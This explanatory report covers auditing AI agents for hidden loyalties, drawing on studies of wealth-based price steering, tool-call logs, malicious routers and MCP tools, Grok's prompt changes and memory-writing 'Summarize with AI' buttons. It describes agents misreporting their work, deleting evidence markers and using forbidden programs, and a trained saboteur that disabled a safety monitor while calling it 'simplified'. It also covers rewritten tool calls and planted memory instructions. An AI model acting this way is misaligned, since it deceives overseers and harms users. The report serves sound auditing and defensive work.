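Priyanshu and colleagues used a factorial design to test whether an AI agent with access to its user's private information would use it as a seller might. Their 32 invented users covered every combination of five attributes with two values each: wealth, type of job, chronic illness, recent life disruption, and neighborhood income. Agents running on 13 models searched catalogues of 200 flights, 200 health insurance plans or 200 computer science doctoral programs, and recommended five options.

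Each user made 20 versions of a request, combining five neutral reasons for asking with four goals. For flights, the goals were to find any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable, or one under $200. The researchers repeated these requests with 13 ways of giving the agent information, such as a profile it could look up or an inbox it could read. Multiplying 32 users, 20 requests, 13 information conditions, three catalogues and 13 models gives 324,480 trials, nearly all of the study's 325,000. A control condition gave the agent no information about the user.

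The researchers measured the gap in the average price of the recommendations:

Δ = E[p(r) | wealthy] − E[p(r) | poor],

where p(r) is the mean price of the five options. To test whether a gap was real, they matched each wealthy user with the poor user who shared the other four attributes, which gave 16 pairs. If wealth had no effect, each pair's difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. The test therefore compares the observed average with those from all 65,536 possible combinations of signs.

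Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The table shows the gap for six models. The agent could look up the user's profile in every column except email.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, full inbox only | Flights, wealth blocked | Flights, job blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $59 | $4 | $224 |
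| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $91 | $17 | $197 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $55 | $1 | $220 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $23 | −$11 | $117 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $41 | −$1 | $123 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $5 | −$2 | $25 |

Most of the difference came from steering wealthy users toward expensive options. Compared with the control condition, private information raised the recommended flight price by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor ones. For insurance, the corresponding changes were $172 and $14.

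Some agents let the user's wealth affect their recommendations even when the user asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. The agents rarely told wealthy users that they had weighed price against anything else. Setting a dollar limit worked better than asking for the cheapest option and brought the gap close to zero for most capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

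Blocking the agent's access to financial information nearly eliminated the gap, but blocking other attributes did not. When the researchers hid the user's job, the flight gap grew in 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect the models put more weight on the financial information that remained. If so, a privacy setting that hides one sensitive attribute can make unequal treatment worse.

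When agents saw only the subject lines of emails, no model showed a significant gap. Claude Opus 4.8 had a flight gap of $248 after reading just two emails, compared with $59 after reading the whole inbox. A likely reason is that agents opened the financial emails first and the other messages then diluted their effect. An auditor who fills a canary's inbox with everyday messages to make it realistic may therefore weaken the signal under test.

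### Unequal treatment without a hidden principal

These agents had no hidden principal. Nobody had told them to spend more of wealthy users' money, and no airline or insurer was paying for recommendations. Users' identities still changed the results by hundreds of dollars, so unequal treatment alone does not show that an agent has a hidden principal. Some wealthy travelers may also prefer a better seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they can't say whether such users were worse off, except when the agent ignored a direct request for the cheapest option.

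The GPT, Gemini and Qwen models also steered the same wealthy and poor users similarly, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 between their recommendations. These models are much more likely to have learned similar habits from similar text than to have come from several companies serving the same secret client. An auditor can therefore run the same canaries through other developers' models for comparison. If only the purchasing assistant treats heads of purchasing differently, an ordinary learned habit becomes a less convincing explanation.

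An agent's ordinary habits can benefit a particular supplier without any secret arrangement. If A sells the most expensive gloves, an assistant that recommends premium products to rich hospitals will favor A. The auditor can distinguish such a habit from a secret arrangement by running the swap test for each canary, since a preference for expensive goods has no effect when the prices are equal. A user's income can also change how an agent treats a real sponsor. In one setting of the sponsored-flight study, Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored option to 74% of high-income users and 27% of low-income ones, although a co-author told Yashee that the pattern sometimes reversed.

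OpenAI objected that the tested version of ChatGPT differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*. The objection is reasonable, because the researchers queried the models through APIs, with their own tools and a neutral system prompt. But it does not show that the shopping product treats rich and poor users alike, and auditors would need to run canary users in that product to find out.

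### AI agents as test users

Testing live products with hundreds of accounts is laborious. Programs can do the work, but they usually follow simple scripts, such as watching every video about one candidate. Morosini and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to choose each account's actions on X. They wrote 14 personas from census data and a survey-based classification of American political views. For every post, the model received the persona's description and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

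The researchers planned 80 accounts per persona. A quarter kept the baseline identity, and the rest showed X a different age, gender or location. GPT-4o received the same description for every account with a given persona, so an account that displayed a woman's name could still behave like the man in its persona. Any general bias in GPT-4o's behavior should therefore largely cancel out when the researchers compare accounts with the same persona.

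From November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28, the accounts were scheduled for eight sessions a day, half on X's algorithmic feed and half on its chronological feed. X showed them more than 200,000 posts. Toxic posts made up a 39% larger share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one, and right-leaning posts made up a 23% larger share. For left-leaning personas, the algorithmic feed raised the share of toxic posts by 80%, but it made no significant difference for right-leaning personas.

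Changing the visible age, gender or location had almost no consistent effect across personas. Two of 18 estimates passed the usual 5% threshold, and neither was significant after correction for the number of tests. But joint tests detected differences in the effects between personas for all six kinds of content measured. Among the estimates for individual personas, 26 of 252 passed the threshold, about twice as many as expected by chance. The same change of identity could increase a type of content for one persona and reduce it for another, so the effects canceled out in the average.

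Morosini and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory because each combination of persona and identity had at most 20 accounts. It does not establish which personas X treated differently. Still, it gives the purchasing audit a good reason to plan comparisons within groups of users from the beginning, because a loyalty that steered large hospitals toward A and small ones away from it could leave A's overall share at 25%.

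### Realism, memory, rules and cost

AI-driven accounts don't necessarily behave like people. On X, they read the replies to 57% of posts but followed only 13 authors in 243,259 decisions. A platform might respond differently to real users, and an agent that recognizes an invented account can behave well for it. An agent might also recognize purchasing canaries if each is a new employee with a flawless record who orders only gloves. The auditor can model the canaries on real staff, including their routine orders and spelling mistakes, as long as paired canaries share the same orders and mistakes.

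The assistant's memory complicates repeated tests. Fresh accounts keep one order from influencing the next, but they can't reveal a loyalty that appears only after a long history. Results can also change as an account ages. On X, the algorithmic feed raised the share of polarizing posts by 48% on an account's first day and by 33% over its first week, after which the estimate stayed stable. A practical compromise is to give several identical canaries the same prepared history and use each one only a few times. The auditor should also check whether users at the same hospital share a memory, because one canary's orders could then influence another's.

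Services also restrict invented accounts. Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts but deployed only 826, because the others failed verification. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues thought that US computer-crime law would make sock puppet audits unworkable in many important cases, and preferred to recruit human testers. Morosini and colleagues cite a 2018 court decision to support breaking terms of service for research, and had a law clinic check their approach. A hospital can add test employees to its own assistant more easily than outside researchers can invent accounts, if its contract allows this, but it can't easily invent another hospital.

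Real employees can fill part of this gap by sending the standard requests from their own accounts. These accounts have genuine histories, but the auditor can't change one attribute and leave the rest alone. Test orders can also cost money and waste an innocent supplier's time. The hospitals could ask the software company to divert the orders before they reach suppliers, but the company would then know which accounts to treat well.

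## What do action records and tool-call logs show, and what do they leave out?

Canary users and planted secrets can reveal that the purchasing assistant treats some people differently or leaks their information, but not how. To find out, an auditor needs a record of the steps between the request and the result. The most useful part is usually the tool-call log, which lists the tool, arguments and result of each call.

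### Reading one order line by line

Suppose a ward manager asks for 40 boxes of medium gloves by Friday, and the log contains five calls.

| Line | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up contract | North Hospital, gloves, end date | March 31 |
| 2 | Search offers | Gloves, medium, 40 boxes | C, A, D and B, all at $240, delivery Thursday |
| 3 | Open offer | Supplier A | Full specification, 900 boxes in stock |
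| 4 | Send message | To A's sales desk: "North Hospital, 40 boxes, glove contract ends March 31" | Delivered |
| 5 | Place order | Supplier A, 40 boxes | Confirmed |

The assistant then tells the manager that it compared the available offers and ordered from A, and that the gloves will arrive on Thursday.

The lookup in line 1 looks unnecessary. The agent doesn't need a contract's end date for a routine order, but it would need the date if it had a loyalty that activates when a contract is due for renewal. An overcautious agent might look up the date anyway, so the auditor should check whether this agent also does so for products that A doesn't sell.

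Line 3 shows that the assistant opened A's offer first, although A was second in the list, and never opened the other three. This may be harmless, since the search results already gave the price and delivery date. But the auditor can count such choices over many runs with shuffled lists. If the bare model opened A first in 25% of runs and the assistant in 45%, about 90 runs per arm would usually be enough to detect the difference, whereas the 8-point gap in orders took about 500. The auditor should choose this measure in advance, because a log contains dozens of things to count.

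Line 4 is the most serious. A's sales desk doesn't need the contract date to deliver gloves, and the message went out before there was an order. Even one message like this needs an explanation, unlike a single order for A. The auditor can see the problem only because the log includes the arguments. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to record agents' actions, recommends that a log record the chosen tool, the arguments, the output and what later used that output. Such a log would also link the date found in line 1 to the message in line 4.

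The final answer leaves out the message and claims a comparison that the log doesn't support. That alone is weak evidence of a hidden principal, because ordinary agents misreport their work too. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions with coding agents, and 22.58% of the misalignment episodes they found were inaccurate self-reports, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a way to check for such mismatches in bulk by translating an agent's plan, report and log into the same six types of action and comparing them.

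### Correct results from forbidden actions

When the gloves an assistant ordered arrive on time, the ward manager has no reason to check the log for anything else the assistant did, such as sending a message. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct result hides a forbidden action. The researchers gave agents ordinary tasks, such as redacting a document or transcribing a recording, and a choice of three programs for each. All three produced the same correct output, but one also did something the task didn't allow, such as sending data out or reading an unrelated file. A sealed environment recorded these effects separately from the output.

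Agents running on 20 models completed the task in 1,412 of 1,500 runs. They used the forbidden program in 167 runs, and the output was correct every time. About 12% of the correct results therefore came from runs that used the forbidden program.

Even better graders would miss some misconduct if they saw only the output. Suppose two runs return the same redacted file, but one also sends the original document to a stranger. Someone who sees only the request, the input and the file has the same evidence about both runs, and so can do no better than chance at picking the bad one. Xu and colleagues state this as a formal result, but it follows directly from the outputs being the same.

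The study also gives some support to treating unopened options as a warning sign. In an initial set of 180 runs, the agents used the forbidden program 27 times. All 27 cases were among the 79 runs in which the agent had inspected only one program, and none were among the 101 in which it had inspected all three. The agents chose how much to inspect, so this comparison can't show that looking further would have prevented the problem, but a follow-up experiment makes that more likely. With the forbidden program at the top of the list, telling agents to compare all three cut its use from 27 of 60 runs to none. When the researchers moved the offending code deeper into the programs' files in some runs, comparison reduced use from 34 of 216 runs to 9 of 216.

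Seven of the models never used the forbidden program when they had a choice. When it was the only program available, they used it in 55 of 175 runs. The purchasing assistant is in the second situation because it has only one tool for placing orders.

### Three records of the same order

Suppose the log of the next order shows nothing wrong. The assistant opens all four offers, orders 40 boxes from D and accurately reports what it did. But the order tool belongs to a marketplace company, and the tool's code sends the order to D and a copy to A. The tool returns only the word "confirmed", so the model has no sign of the copy and can't report it. This is plausible, because outside testers have caught real tools and routers diverting data.

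There are up to three records of this order, and only two of them contain the copy.

| Record | Who writes it | Who could alter it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log | The software company's scaffold | The software company, or the agent if it can edit the files | One order to D, confirmed |
| The tool provider's log | The marketplace's server | The marketplace | One order received, one message to D and one to A |
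| Network traffic | Whoever runs the network around that server, such as a hosting company | That operator | Two outgoing connections, to D and to A |

The agent's own log is the easiest record to get and often the least independent. Many agents reach customers through resellers, and *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reseller that stores the log for billing can also read and change all of it. If the software company favors A, it too can read and change the log.

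Agents can also spoil the evidence, whether or not they mean to. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) placed a file where an agent's programs would load it by mistake in place of a standard component. The file left a marker each time it ran. In one trial, an agent running on GLM-5.3 reported that the file had never run, although an independent log had recorded 19 executions. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna deleted the marker in one trial and overwrote it with a summary of its task in another. A third agent wrote its own report to the marker's location without ever running the file. An investigator who looked only at the folder's final state would have drawn the wrong conclusion in the last three trials and perhaps in the first, where the agent's report would also have misled them. The file system's history, which the agents did not control, showed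 what had happened in each trial.

The tool provider's log shows what the tool did after the agent called it. But the marketplace wrote the code that copies the order, and could just as easily have made it leave the copy out of the log. The log is most useful when the provider is honest and someone else is the suspect, or when a dishonest employee changed the tool but forgot to change what it logs.

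Network traffic captured by a third party is the hardest record for either company to falsify. It has to be captured at the marketplace's server, where the copy is sent from, because the hospital's own network carries only the traffic between its staff and the assistant. Encryption usually hides the content, so the capture shows only the destination, the time and the amount of data. A connection to A proves little on its own, because A sells through the same marketplace and exchanges data with it all day. The auditor could place 20 test orders with D at random times and check whether a connection to A follows each one within a second or two. This check would miss copies sent in one nightly batch, but the auditor might still detect those by planting a secret in an order and finding that A has it.

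Some monitoring software tries to join these records. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes AgentSight, which matches the traffic between an agent and its model with effects that the operating system observes. AgentSight would catch a tool that runs on the same machine as the agent and opens a connection nobody asked for. It would miss the copy in this example, because the marketplace's code runs elsewhere.

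### Can a scanner find the copying code?

If the auditor can get the tool's code, a security scanner might find the problem before anyone places an order. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested six scanners on 5,727 real tools, each with one of 13 harmful behaviors added. The behavior closest to the copied order is sending the tool's inputs to an outside address. The first column of figures gives the share of such tools that each scanner missed. The second pools the study's results for 11 categories of honest software into a single rate.

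| Scanner | Missed tools that send their inputs elsewhere | Flagged honest software |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 0% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 66% | 36% |
| Semgrep | 63% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 47% | 38% |
| Bandit | 17% | 63% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 14% | 1% |
| Any of the six | 9% | 66% |

VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, missed all 100 tools in its sample. Bandit caught most of the harmful tools, but it also flagged most of the honest ones, so its warnings are weak evidence that a tool is harmful. Cisco's scanner did far better than the rest on this behavior. It did much worse on other behaviors, missing 90% of the tools that searched for stored passwords and every tool that planted false entries in an agent's memory.

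Even Cisco's result may not carry over to an order tool, which is meant to send data to suppliers. The scanner would need information showing that this particular order should go only to D. Scanners of this kind also need the source code, and a marketplace that runs the tool on its own server doesn't have to provide it. Using the tool wouldn't expose the problem either. Hu and colleagues ran 130 of their altered tools by hand, and all still worked as advertised.

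### What makes a record trustworthy

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. One is action recoverability, which means the record includes every action that matters, in enough detail to reconstruct it. A line reading only "message sent" would not meet this condition, even though it records the action.

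Lifecycle coverage is about whether a log records what happened around each action, including retries, approvals and handoffs. Suppose the assistant tried to order 80 boxes from A, a spending limit blocked the order, and the assistant then placed two orders of 40. A log of completed orders would show two ordinary purchases and no sign of the attempt to get around the limit.

Policy checkability means that the record contains the fields needed to decide whether someone broke a rule. Suppose a hospital's rule is that only the chosen supplier may receive an order's details. If the log doesn't record recipients, the right verdict on compliance is "undecidable", however many entries the log has. The hospital should write its rules first and then check that the log has a field for each thing they refer to.

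To attribute responsibility, an auditor needs a complete record from the user through the agent and its tools to the outside service. That record can easily have gaps when agents delegate. For example, the log might show that a subagent ordered from vendor A but omit the main agent's instruction to consider only A. The auditor would then examine the subagent instead of the main agent.

How far an auditor can trust these records depends on their integrity, which Nian and colleagues grade from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, the system prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. At level 2, each entry includes a short digest computed from the previous entry, so changing one breaks the chain of digests from that point on. At level 3, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.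 Only two of the approaches to agent safety and accountability that the researchers reviewed protected their records against tampering.

Protecting records adds too little delay to justify leaving them unprotected. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, linked records. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

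But a signature shows only that nobody has changed an entry since it was signed, not that the entry was true or complete. If the software company holds the signing key, it can sign a false log, or change an entry and rebuild the whole chain. Sending the latest digest to the hospital every day would let the hospital detect later rewriting. In the case of the copied order, the agent's log could pass every integrity check and still contain no trace of A.

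### Reading thousands of trajectories

An audit with 500 runs per arm produces far more text than a person can read closely. Ordinary programs can first count how often the assistant opened each offer and list every recipient who isn't an approved supplier. A language model can then score each trajectory and explain the score, and people can read the trajectories that look worst.

The model that reads the evidence shouldn't be able to change it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for scientific research, gives its audit agents tools for reading and searching files but none for editing them. A trajectory also contains text from suppliers' catalogues, which might include instructions aimed at whatever model reads the trajectory.

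A log lists steps only in order of time, so it also helps to reconstruct how they are connected. *AgentTrails* (2026) infers which steps depended on which earlier results and aligns several runs to compare them. This could show how often a contract date ends up in a message to A. Nobody has yet tested the method on very large collections.

Anthropic has tested how well a model and a person can do this kind of work together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to avoid detection. They ran the company's automated auditor on these three models and on two others not trained to sabotage, with settings that generate about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who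 didn't know which models were which then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

On its own, the automated auditor found one of the three, the model with the most blatant training. The researcher caught the other two by reading transcripts with high scores for worrying behavior, and classified all five models correctly. In one transcript, someone asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model made the functions that load the monitor's warning patterns return empty lists, which left the monitor unable to detect anything. It then reported that it had "simplified" the detector and that the service was fixed, which was misleading but not quite a lie.

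The automated auditor did find this kind of evidence. Its scores and summaries for individual transcripts were almost always right, but the evidence disappeared when the auditor combined them. If three transcripts score 10 and the other 2,097 average 2, the overall average is 2.01. The two honest models also misbehaved in various minor ways, so the averages stood out even less. If the comparison had been with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less, the automated auditor would have succeeded on its own.

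Someone should therefore read the purchasing assistant's highest-scoring trajectories even if the average looks normal, because message 4 in the invented log might occur once in a thousand orders. Reading the extremes will not reveal a preference among equivalent offers, which requires counting over many runs. Treutlein and colleagues say they have not seen their automated auditors do this kind of analysis effectively. They also expect saboteurs that make only plausible mistakes, or that notice the audit, to be much harder to catch.

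### Logs without the reasoning

Many records include the tool calls but not the model's reasoning, the text it writes to itself before acting. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who developed the AgentProv test, report that 82.8% of commercial agent platforms provide records like this. The figure comes from a survey of 29 platforms in *On Protecting Agentic Systems’ Intellectual Property via Watermarking* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The survey placed 24 in a middle category between full and minimal visibility. Three others showed everything, and two, Devin and Workday Illuminate, showed little beyond the final output.

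According to the paper's appendix, which sets out the classification, platforms in the middle category show actions and summarized reasoning and hide only the raw reasoning, but according to the main text, they hide the reasoning and the tools' results. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, citing the same survey for the statement that 82.8% of platforms "expose only the final action stream". Whether the tools' results are visible matters to an auditor because, without them, line 2 of the invented log would not show which offers the assistant had to choose from.

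We can also infer little from the percentage about agents in use. The 29 entries include frameworks such as CrewAI and Semantic Kernel, which developers build into their own software, and the survey counts each entry once, however many customers it has. It classifies default settings, but a software company could often record more than the defaults provide, and a ward manager will often see less.

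Model developers also differ in how much of the reasoning they show users. In March 2026, *When the Chain Breaks* listed DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as showing the raw reasoning, and Anthropic as showing a summary. The developer controls what goes into such a summary, so it may omit reasoning the auditor needs.

Without the assistant's reasoning, the auditor loses the most direct clue to why it did something. The log shows that the assistant opened only A's offer. The reasoning might show that it stopped there because A met every requirement and further reading would waste time, or because the system prompt calls A a preferred partner. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that, in general, nobody can faithfully reconstruct such reasons from the system's recorded state.

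The auditor can also miss information the agent had but didn't share. In a case from *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), a customer wanted to cancel one item of an order, but the shop's system could only cancel the whole order. The agent noted this in its private reasoning but didn't tell the customer before asking for confirmation. Similarly, the purchasing assistant might note that D offers a discount but not mention it.

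Good behavior can also be misleading. In another of Treutlein and colleagues' transcripts, an employee pressed a saboteur to release a model without authorization. The saboteur checked the rules and refused, so its actions looked exemplary. But in its reasoning, it referred to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether refusing might earn it more freedom to do so later.

Still, a model's stated reasoning is more useful for suggesting tests than as proof. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which biased prompts changed models' answers, but the models gave plausible explanations that did not reflect the real cause. An assistant could favor A for another reason and sincerely attribute the choice to A's delivery record. A swap test that gives D the same delivery record can check that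 explanation.

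## What have outside testers caught in live systems?

Journalists, security researchers and ordinary users have caught several live systems serving someone whose influence users did not know about. The causes lay in layers where supplier A could also hide a preference, though none of these systems ordered gloves.

### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which also answers questions publicly on Musk's social network, X. Three times in 2025, outsiders found Grok protecting Musk, echoing his opinions or looking them up.

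The first case came in February, within days of Grok 3's release. Users turned on a setting that displays the model's reasoning and asked who spread the most misinformation. According to TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025), the reasoning referred to an explicit instruction not to mention Musk or Donald Trump. TechCrunch reproduced this once, but Grok was naming Trump again by the morning of February 23. Users also found the line in the system prompt. It read "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). The line restricted the evidence Grok could use, much as a search tool would if it omitted D's discount.

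Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk had no part in it, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out. He also took the episode as proof that keeping the prompt visible to users works. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) points out that the same prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this instruction kept the text from appearing in answers by accident.

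In April, The Decoder asked Grok again who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok had earlier named Trump and Musk, but now both Grok 2 and Grok 3 called the question hard to settle, even when the reporter rephrased it. xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or a change elsewhere in the software could explain the new answers. Someone monitoring only the prompt would have missed the shift, which was visible because people had kept the old answers.

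The second case began at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, when someone changed the prompt for the Grok account that replies to users on X. Grok then started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that Musk has promoted, in answers about baseball, video games and a streaming service. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, with documenting this first. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and these repeatedly made nearly the same points.

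Golbeck also suspected that a mistake made the response come up far more often than its author had planned. If so, the mistake exposed the instruction. A hospital assistant with the same fault would recommend A's gloves to someone asking about the canteen menu. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, each answer might have passed for an ordinary opinion, and someone would probably have had to compare many answers to find the instruction.

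xAI fixed the prompt the same day and explained itself late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change. Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial politics was ‘unauthorized’* (2025) reports that the company blamed an unauthorized modification by an employee who had got around its review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to monitor answers around the clock. The phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok, which used it in a reply to xAI's statement, according to NDTV's *A Rogue Employee Tweaked My Prompts* (2025). A chatbot can't see who edited its prompt, so this reply does nothing to confirm the company's account. X also appears to have deleted many of the May replies, so an outside tester should save answers immediately.

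### Why did Grok 4 look up Musk's opinions?

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Two days later, Willison (2025), in *Grok*, described asking it for one word on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The displayed reasoning showed that Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before it answered "Israel". In an answer to a similar question from the data scientist Jeremy Howard, 54 of 64 citations concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The behavior was not constant. In a run that another user reported, Grok 4 looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

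Willison then ran a small differential test by changing "who do you support" to "who should one support". Grok 4 ran five searches and produced a long answer with a table of arguments on both sides. The system prompt it repeated on request did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model had inferred whose views to consult from the facts that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI.

xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. It listed the searches among "a couple of issues" and added a line to the prompt requiring answers independent of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A note in the prompt two days earlier had said this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The word "unintended" was Willison's, although xAI's statements amount to the same claim.

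The effect of the wording supports that claim, since a deliberately planted loyalty to Musk probably wouldn't depend on the word "you". But this evidence comes from very few runs of a model whose answers vary, and the prompt can't show what happened in training. If xAI's account is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty by Kwon and colleagues' definition, because nobody caused the tendency on purpose. Even so, users who didn't open the reasoning could have received an answer shaped by Musk's views without knowing it.

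The New York Times also ran a planned test of Grok. According to The Decoder, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok's API with system prompts that xAI had used at various times. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left. Replaying old prompts is a good way to isolate their effect, but the results may not match the public chatbot, since circulated prompts reproduced the behavior of other companies' websites poorly. Much of the slant was also no secret, since Musk had publicly complained that Grok was too "woke" and promised to fix it.

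### 428 routers and some planted keys

A router is a service, such as the relays discussed earlier, that forwards an agent's requests to a model and returns the answers. The router's operator helps run the agent, so an operator who secretly exploits the traffic is a hidden principal and not just an outside attacker.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers, 28 bought from online sellers and 400 collected free from public communities. According to Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers opened an account with each router, ran a coding agent through it in a sealed environment, and executed every tool call that came back. They watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs, and a second AI agent reviewed anything suspicious.

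Nine routers, one paid and eight free, rewrote tool calls so that the agent would run an attacker's command or install an attacker's software. The altered call arrives in the correct format, and none of the major model providers signs its tool calls, so the agent can't check whether the call it received is the one the model wrote.

Stolen credentials are even harder to spot, because a router can copy a password and pass everything on unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore sent access keys for their own accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, through the routers and matched any later activity at AWS to the key used. Someone used keys that had passed through 17 of the free routers. One free router also led to the theft of less than $50 in cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. That makes 18 routers in total, unless the one linked to the wallet was among the 17.

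The use of a stolen key doesn't always show who stole it, because routers often buy access from other routers and a customer sees only the first in the chain. The count of 17 is also a minimum, because a thief who stores a key without using it goes undetected.

Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys and showed how easily traffic ends up with strangers. Other operators built the decoys into their own services. The decoys then received 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from people who had probably never heard of the decoys, and the traffic exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was running commands without asking its user for approval, so it would have run a rewritten command too.

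Two of the nine routers that rewrote tool calls did so selectively. One began only after it had handled 50 requests, and the other did it only when the agent could run commands without approval and the project used the programming language Rust or Go. Liu and colleagues accept that other routers may have had conditions their tests never met. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, propose to avoid the problem by using sealed hardware to run the part of a router that reads messages. The customer's software checks which code is running there before it sends anything, and the protection adds about six milliseconds per request.

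The figures don't show whether paying for a router makes it safer. One bad router out of 28 paid ones is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 18%. No paid router led to the use of a planted key, but a sample of 28 would give that result about 30% of the time even if paid routers stole keys as often as free ones. The sample also came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and left out routers sold to large companies. The later study of 20 relays confirmed no malicious additions, but if 9 in 428 were the general rate, a sample of 20 would contain no such router about two times in three.

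### An email tool with an extra recipient

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a program that let agents send messages through the email service Postmark, was secretly copying its users' email. The program was an MCP server, which means it provided tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Its author had taken the code of Postmark's official program, added one line that put the author's own address in the blind-copy field of every message, and published the result under the same name.

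This is almost exactly the invented order tool that sends a copy to supplier A, and the agent again saw only a report of success. Recipients can't see a blind copy either, but the extra address would appear in the sender's mail logs, where Koi advised users to search for it.

Koi found the line with software that scans published packages for suspicious changes between versions, not by testing an agent. Version 1.0.16 set off an alert. It was released on September 17, according to The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025), and SC Media reported Koi's disclosure on September 25, so the copying had gone on for about eight days. The package's author did not reply when Koi asked for an explanation, but deleted the package. This did not remove it from computers where people had already installed it.

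The Postmark-MCP package had probably been available for only two days when its malicious version appeared. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives September 15 as the upload date, whereas Koi describes 15 harmless versions and suggests that the tool had earned users' trust over months. The damage is also uncertain. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were copied each day, but it measured only the number of downloads, which was 1,500 a week. It guessed that a fifth were in active use and assumed that each of those 300 organizations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi also sells protection against such packages.

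A much larger case followed in July 2026. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a malicious skill that people installed more than 1.7 million times. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent loads to learn a task, and this one collected passwords and access keys from developers' computers. The paper also reports that the hosting sites removed the skill within 12 hours of being notified, but copies survived on other sites and on users' machines.

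### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request for a summary already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some of these requests also contained an instruction to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source or to recommend it first. An assistant that saved this instruction to memory could favor the company weeks later, when the user had forgotten the button.

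Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies while reviewing 60 days of AI-related links in email. The companies were real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some prompts put whole paragraphs of advertising into the assistant's memory. The researchers traced the practice to free tools that marketers can add to a website. The makers of one tool promoted it as a "growth hack".

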